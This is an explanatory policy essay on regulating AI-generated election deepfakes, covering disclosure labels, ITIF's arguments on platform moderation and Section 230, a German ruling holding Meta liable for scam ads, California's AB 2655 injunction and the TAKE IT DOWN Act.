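Research on fact-checking offers indirect evidence about the effect of labels. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Labels contain less information than fact-checks. Goldberg points out that most state laws require a notice that content is manipulated, but not a statement of whether its message is false. A label would therefore probably do more to correct beliefs about a particular video than to change opinions of the person in it. Goldberg has proposed notices that identify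 which parts of an ad are AI-generated, so that viewers can judge each part separately.

The possible benefit of labels also depends on how much advertising changes votes. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and estimated an average effect of zero on candidate choice in US general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. If ordinary ads persuade so few people, many unlabeled deepfakes probably do little damage for labels to prevent. But these studies tested normal campaigning rather than convincing fabrications.

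### The arguments over requiring labels

The best argument for a disclosure requirement is that it informs voters without removing any content. Paxton's campaign could have run its ad under such a rule, and viewers would have known that Talarico never spoke those words. Even if the label had little effect, the rule would have restricted very little speech.

However, a compulsory label restricts speakers because the government is requiring them to add words to their own political message, which courts treat as compelled speech. Christopher Kohls raised this objection against AB 2839, and Judge Mendez accepted it for satire. Goldberg notes that concern about free speech also led Louisiana's governor to veto two earlier deepfake bills. A short notice on a paid ad that attributes fabricated statements to a candidate is easier to defend than a large notice on a joke.

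Labels on harmless edits are a problem mainly for the broadest rules, which require a label for any use of AI. In the consultants' association's 2026 survey, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Much of that use is for scripts, data analysis and fundraising emails, but as AI becomes part of ordinary editing software, such rules could put labels on most campaign videos. The labels would then no longer help voters tell a cleaned-up soundtrack from an invented speech. A rule limited to deceptive depictions avoids this problem but requires officials or judges to decide what is deceptive. Those decisions will be contentious when one party makes most of the ads, as in the October count, where Republican sponsors accounted for 81 percent.

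Castro conceded that people who intend to deceive may ignore the rule. Foreign adversaries are beyond the reach of state law, and an anonymous caller like the one behind the New Hampshire robocall has no reason to label a fake. If voters come to expect labels, an unlabeled fake might seem more credible. The objection is weaker for the paid ads of 2026, because their sponsors were largely campaigns and political groups that buy airtime openly, and a state can identify and fine them.

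Even against these sponsors, enforcement may come too late. Castro wanted to let candidates ask a court to stop an unlabeled deepfake, and to let them seek compensation and punitive damages. Goldberg says a candidate who needs an order before election day must usually ask for it before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and that the ad keeps running if the candidate waits. He recommends letting local prosecutors bring cases too, since they know the local campaigns and a candidate for a minor office may not be able to afford a lawyer.

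## What platforms should do about misleading political content

A platform can remove a fake, label it or show it to fewer people, even when its maker is anonymous and adds no label. Johnson has written much more about platforms than about campaigns. She and Castro have argued that companies should keep making these decisions, but under published rules and with a right of appeal. She has also consistently opposed making platforms broadly liable for what their users post.

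### The 2022 report

In an October 2022 ITIF report, Johnson and Castro wrote that many conservatives think the large platforms censor them, while many liberals think they do too little about hate speech and election disinformation. Almost any decision about a disputed post therefore angers one side. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, some critics said platforms had acted too late against false claims of a stolen election, and others objected that they had banned a sitting president. Johnson and Castro called this a "crisis of legitimacy". They thought companies could not resolve it alone, partly because many people don't accept that private companies should make these decisions.

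The report defines political speech as any noncommercial speech on a matter of public concern that the First Amendment protects, which covers both a candidate's advertisement and a stranger's comment. Most campaign deepfakes would fit this definition, except those that amount to defamation or fraud. But the report never mentions deepfakes, so applying it to them is an inference.

Johnson and Castro rejected more than a dozen options. Leaving companies alone has some merit, since public pressure led Facebook to tighten its checks on advertisers after Russia's 2016 influence campaign. But they feared that growing frustration would push legislators to pass worse laws, and that other governments would set the rules in the meantime. Asking users to moderate would take a lot of volunteer time and could let an organized minority take control. Industry-wide standards would leave dissatisfied users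 with fewer alternatives, and companies would still get the blame.

Treating platforms as common carriers, applying the First Amendment to them, or nationalizing them would stop them from removing lawful speech. Johnson and Castro rejected all three options because so much harmful material is lawful. Facebook removed 22.5 million posts under its hate speech rules in three months of 2020, and it would have to keep much of that material if it had to carry all lawful speech.

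They thought breaking up the largest companies would leave smaller ones with less money for moderation and might deepen polarization. If services had to connect with one another, a user banned from one could keep sending messages to it from another. Restricting ranking algorithms and targeted advertising would remove features that users value and revenue that keeps services free. Company oversight boards are expensive and remain tied to the companies they oversee. A national commission was closer to what they wanted, but they considered the problem international.

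Johnson and Castro's discussion of an "equal time" rule is the most relevant to campaign deepfakes. The rule would let a candidate buy access to the audience an opponent had targeted and correct false claims. Johnson and Castro objected that much false political content is not advertising and does not come from candidates. For paid ads, they preferred a law requiring platforms to disclose more about political advertising and make reasonable efforts to keep out foreign buyers. Voters could use those disclosures to find out who paid for a fabricated video, but not whether it was fabricated.

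### The three proposals and what became of them

Johnson and Castro's main proposal was an international forum to write voluntary guidelines for content moderation. The US government would start it with a ten-year grant of unspecified size, and companies, governments and civil society groups from the G7 democracies would govern it. The forum would define types of harmful content and advise platforms on what to tell users whose posts they remove or label, how to run appeals, and which outside groups to trust to flag problems. It would not decide what every platform must take down.

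Because the guidelines would be voluntary, they would avoid most First Amendment objections. But the left and right disagree largely about which posts should stay up, and a forum that leaves this decision to each platform may not settle the dispute. Johnson and Castro acknowledged that companies might ignore the guidelines and that agreement would be harder to reach internationally than within one country. The United States does not appear to have funded such a forum.

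They also wanted the government to help platforms respond to state-sponsored disinformation, through research grants and better sharing of information about threats. The federal government has since cut back on both. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, which had passed warnings to platforms. That April the National Science Foundation canceled many grants for research on misinformation.

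The remaining proposal was a transparency law requiring platforms to publish their rules, enforce them consistently, let users appeal and report annually on removals and appeals. Most large platforms already published their rules, so the law would mainly add legal duties to enforce them consistently, hear appeals and report results.

The duty to be consistent is the weakest part. Johnson and Castro criticized another bill, the PACT Act, for letting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish platforms that failed to remove content their own rules prohibited. They warned that companies would respond by writing looser rules, and a legal duty of consistent enforcement could have the same effect. They also did not say who would enforce the duty. Enforcing it would require officials to review editorial choices, which the Supreme Court treated as expressive activity in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024.

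Annual reports are easier to defend, although they too can raise constitutional problems. California's AB 587 required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Johnson and Castro's version would be less vulnerable because platforms would report on how they enforce their own rules, not on categories chosen by the state.

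Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, Farid Johnson (2026) recommended on behalf of the Knight First Amendment Institute that Congress keep Section 230 but make its protection conditional on transparency, privacy and interoperability. Johnson and Castro share her interest in transparency, but they oppose interoperability mandates and have criticized using Section 230 as a bargaining chip. In October 2026, according to her ITIF profile, Ashley Johnson recommended transparency and independent research to an Australian parliamentary committee as an alternative to banning personalized recommendations.

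### Why Johnson resists platform liability

Johnson's argument is about incentives. Suppose a politician complains that a video is defamatory and the platform can't tell whether the complaint is right. If the platform could be liable for leaving up an unlawful video, wrongly keeping it might lead to an expensive lawsuit, while wrongly removing it would mean losing one post. The safe choice is to remove anything doubtful, including lawful criticism, which is a problem legal scholars call collateral censorship.

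Johnson warned in a 2020 ITIF statement that without Section 230, online services would have to remove "unpopular political views" that could get the services into legal trouble. She developed the argument in ITIF's *Sunsetting Section 230 Will Make the Internet Worse for Everyone* (2024), about a draft bill to end Section 230. She argued that services would probably win most of the resulting lawsuits on First Amendment grounds, but only after paying to fight them. Some smaller services would close, and larger ones might adopt stricter rules. She expected those rules to affect both conservatives and movements such as Black Lives Matter.

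The best evidence for this comes from a 2018 law that removed part of Section 230's protection for sex trafficking. ITIF's *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (Johnson and Castro, 2021) describes how Craigslist closed its personal ads and some storage and messaging services removed lawful adult content. Services can drop a whole category of content when separating lawful from unlawful material is too risky. Large platforms might be more reluctant to drop political content, which attracts more users than personal ads did on most sites.

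In the 2021 report, Johnson and Castro proposed denying Section 230's protection to services that act in bad faith, while limiting the financial liability of those that follow industry standards against illegal activity. They also wanted broader federal criminal law, and suggested it might cover deepfakes and foreign interference in US elections. Section 230 does not shield services from federal criminal law, so such laws could apply to a service that takes part in a crime without making every platform liable for what its users do. However, Johnson said in a 2021 ITIF statement that reforming liability would not settle the debate over political speech, which she called a separate issue.

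The office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, by contrast, argues in *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025) that Section 230's liability shield gives platforms too little incentive to protect users. The bill, the Deepfake Liability Act, would require platforms to have a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations in order to keep that shield. Johnson and Castro reply to this kind of criticism that advertisers already push large platforms to remove harmful material. Sites that make money from abuse face less of that pressure, so Johnson and Castro proposed the good faith condition.

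### The German ruling on scam ads

In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) applied the same reasoning to fraud. On 17 September 2026, a German court held Meta liable for ads on Facebook and Instagram that used a business's logo and pictures of its founder to promote allegedly fraudulent investments. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses knowledge-based liability, which generally protects a platform that doesn't know about illegal content and removes it quickly after learning of it. According to Johnson, the judges relied on an earlier European ruling and denied Meta that protection because its algorithms controlled how the ads reached users.

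Johnson objected that a platform can rank content without knowing what is in it. Algorithms sort huge numbers of posts automatically, so treating ranking as knowledge would in effect require platforms to know about every illegal item they carry. She also argued that liability for Meta would not deter the people running the scams, and that enforcement should focus on them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has similarly warned that the European ruling, *Coyote System*, wrongly equates organizing content with controlling it.

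The facts of the German case are less favorable to Meta than Johnson's account suggests. The plaintiff said it had reported about 260 violations in August 2024 alone and that removal had taken as long as 62 days, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu*. If so, Meta could have been liable even under the rule Johnson defends, because it knew about the ads and did not remove them quickly. She may still be right that the court's reasoning was too broad.

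Nobody had identified the people who placed the ads either, so taking action against them would have been difficult. Enforcement against creators is more practical for most of the AI-made campaign ads of 2026, because their sponsors were generally known. It is harder for anonymous election deepfakes, as it was for the German scams.

Johnson resists expanding liability beyond existing law in both Europe and the United States, so her article does not mean she would accept the European rule in the United States. Section 230 generally protects a platform even after someone tells it that a post is unlawful, so knowledge-based liability would be stricter for US companies. In 2021 she and Castro warned that liability based on "actual knowledge" can lead services to moderate less, since a service that looks for unlawful content is more likely to know about it.

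### California's AB 2655

AB 2655, a California election law, raised this same disagreement. Governor Newsom signed it with AB 2839 in September 2024, and it applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. Platforms had to give residents a way to report deceptive election content and respond to reports within 36 hours. In the 120 days before an election, they had to remove qualifying fakes within 72 hours of a report. They also had to label certain other fakes. Candidates and public officials could ask a court to order compliance. The law exempted satire and parody.

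Supporters of Assemblymember Marc Berman's bill argued that generative AI had made this kind of election fraud easy. According to the bill's legislative findings, someone could in a few clicks fabricate a candidate taking a bribe or an election official admitting that voting machines were insecure. There are good practical reasons to involve platforms. The creator may be anonymous or abroad, and an order against one person does little about copies others have posted. If distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued, platforms are also where a rule can have the most effect.

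X, Rumble, the satire site The Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls were among those who challenged California's AB 2655. They argued that the law would force platforms to censor users and "severely chill important political speech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Judge Mendez ruled for them from the bench on 5 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) states that the law "violates and is preempted by Section 230".

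Deciding whether to carry or remove someone else's material is a publisher's job. A law that lets a court overrule that decision treats the platform as the publisher of its users' posts, which Section 230 prohibits. California could lose on this ground even if it has a compelling interest in honest elections.

The ruling supports Johnson's view that Section 230 is a barrier to state liability laws, but it does not show whether platforms would remove too much, as she predicts. AB 2655's design gave some reason to expect that they would. Candidates could sue over a post that stayed up, while users whose lawful satire was removed had no similar remedy, and platforms had only three days to tell such satire from content the law covered. But the law provided for court orders, not damages, so mistakes would have cost platforms less than in the lawsuits Johnson usually describes. Mendez blocked the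 law before California held a statewide candidate election under it, so there is no useful record of how platforms would have behaved.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where Kurtzberg, Abrams and Rozbruch represented X in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled. Even if California wins on Section 230, it must still overcome the First Amendment claims that Mendez left undecided.

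### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid notice and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process, and the FTC enforces the requirement, according to Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act*. Congress, unlike California, can create such a duty despite Section 230.

Alex Ambrose of ITIF welcomed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, saying it would reduce exploitative material "without infringing on anyone's right to access other lawful content online". This is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Castro's earlier arguments. In 2021 they argued that removing content on notice invites invalid complaints and that users can evade removal by reposting slightly altered copies. In 2022 they warned that the PACT Act's four-day deadline for illegal content, twice as long as the TAKE IT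 DOWN Act's, could lead platforms to remove lawful posts.

The criminal part of the act fits their earlier work better, since they had suggested federal laws against nonconsensual pornography and deepfakes. Johnson does not appear to have commented publicly on the 48-hour rule, so the tension is between ITIF's positions, not between two of her own statements.

Differences in the content justify much of the difference in treatment. A moderator reviewing a complaint about a sexual image must decide whether it shows an identifiable person and whether that person consented, but not whether the image is real, because real and fake images are both covered. For an election deepfake, the moderator may have to judge whether the event happened, whether viewers would believe it, whether it could damage a candidate and whether it is satire. The complaint may also come from a politician who just wants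 criticism removed. A mistaken removal could deprive voters of information just before they vote, while wrongly removing a sexual image usually does little harm to public debate.

The difference does not remove the risk of abuse. An image does not show whether the person in it consented, so a false complaint can look valid. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* criticizes the act for lacking safeguards against bad-faith requests, which could silence satire, journalism and political speech. The group adds that the deadline encourages platforms to comply without checking, and that automated filters for copies often catch lawful material. One possible safeguard comes from copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. The service must then restore it unless the complainant takes further action within a set time.

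A narrow removal rule could also work for some election content. Congress could require platforms to remove posts that give a false polling date or location once an election official confirms the error, which would leave moderators with much less to judge. Johnson has not proposed this. It would fit her preference for defined harms better than AB 2655 did, but it would still conflict with her general resistance to platform liability.

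### Changes in voluntary moderation

If the law does not require platforms to remove misleading political content, voters depend on what companies choose to do. For a time, companies moved toward stricter rules on AI. Before the 2024 US election, Google and Meta began requiring political advertisers to disclose certain AI-made or altered content. In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord in Munich promising to work on detecting and labeling deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord resembled the voluntary guidelines Johnson and Castro had wanted, but the companies wrote it themselves and no outside body enforced it.

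Platforms loosened other policies. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program and rely on notes written by users, modeled on X's Community Notes. Community Notes began as a pilot called Birdwatch. Johnson and Castro discussed the pilot in 2022, when they called crowdsourcing a potentially important tool but doubted that it could settle disputes over political speech.

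These reversals show that voluntary commitments do little to bind a company. Johnson and Castro's transparency law would have made Meta publish its new rules and report how it enforced them, but would not have required it to keep its fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the change by saying fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. His explanation fits the loss of legitimacy Johnson and Castro described, but Meta changed its policy on its own, without the independent forum they thought necessary to restore trust.
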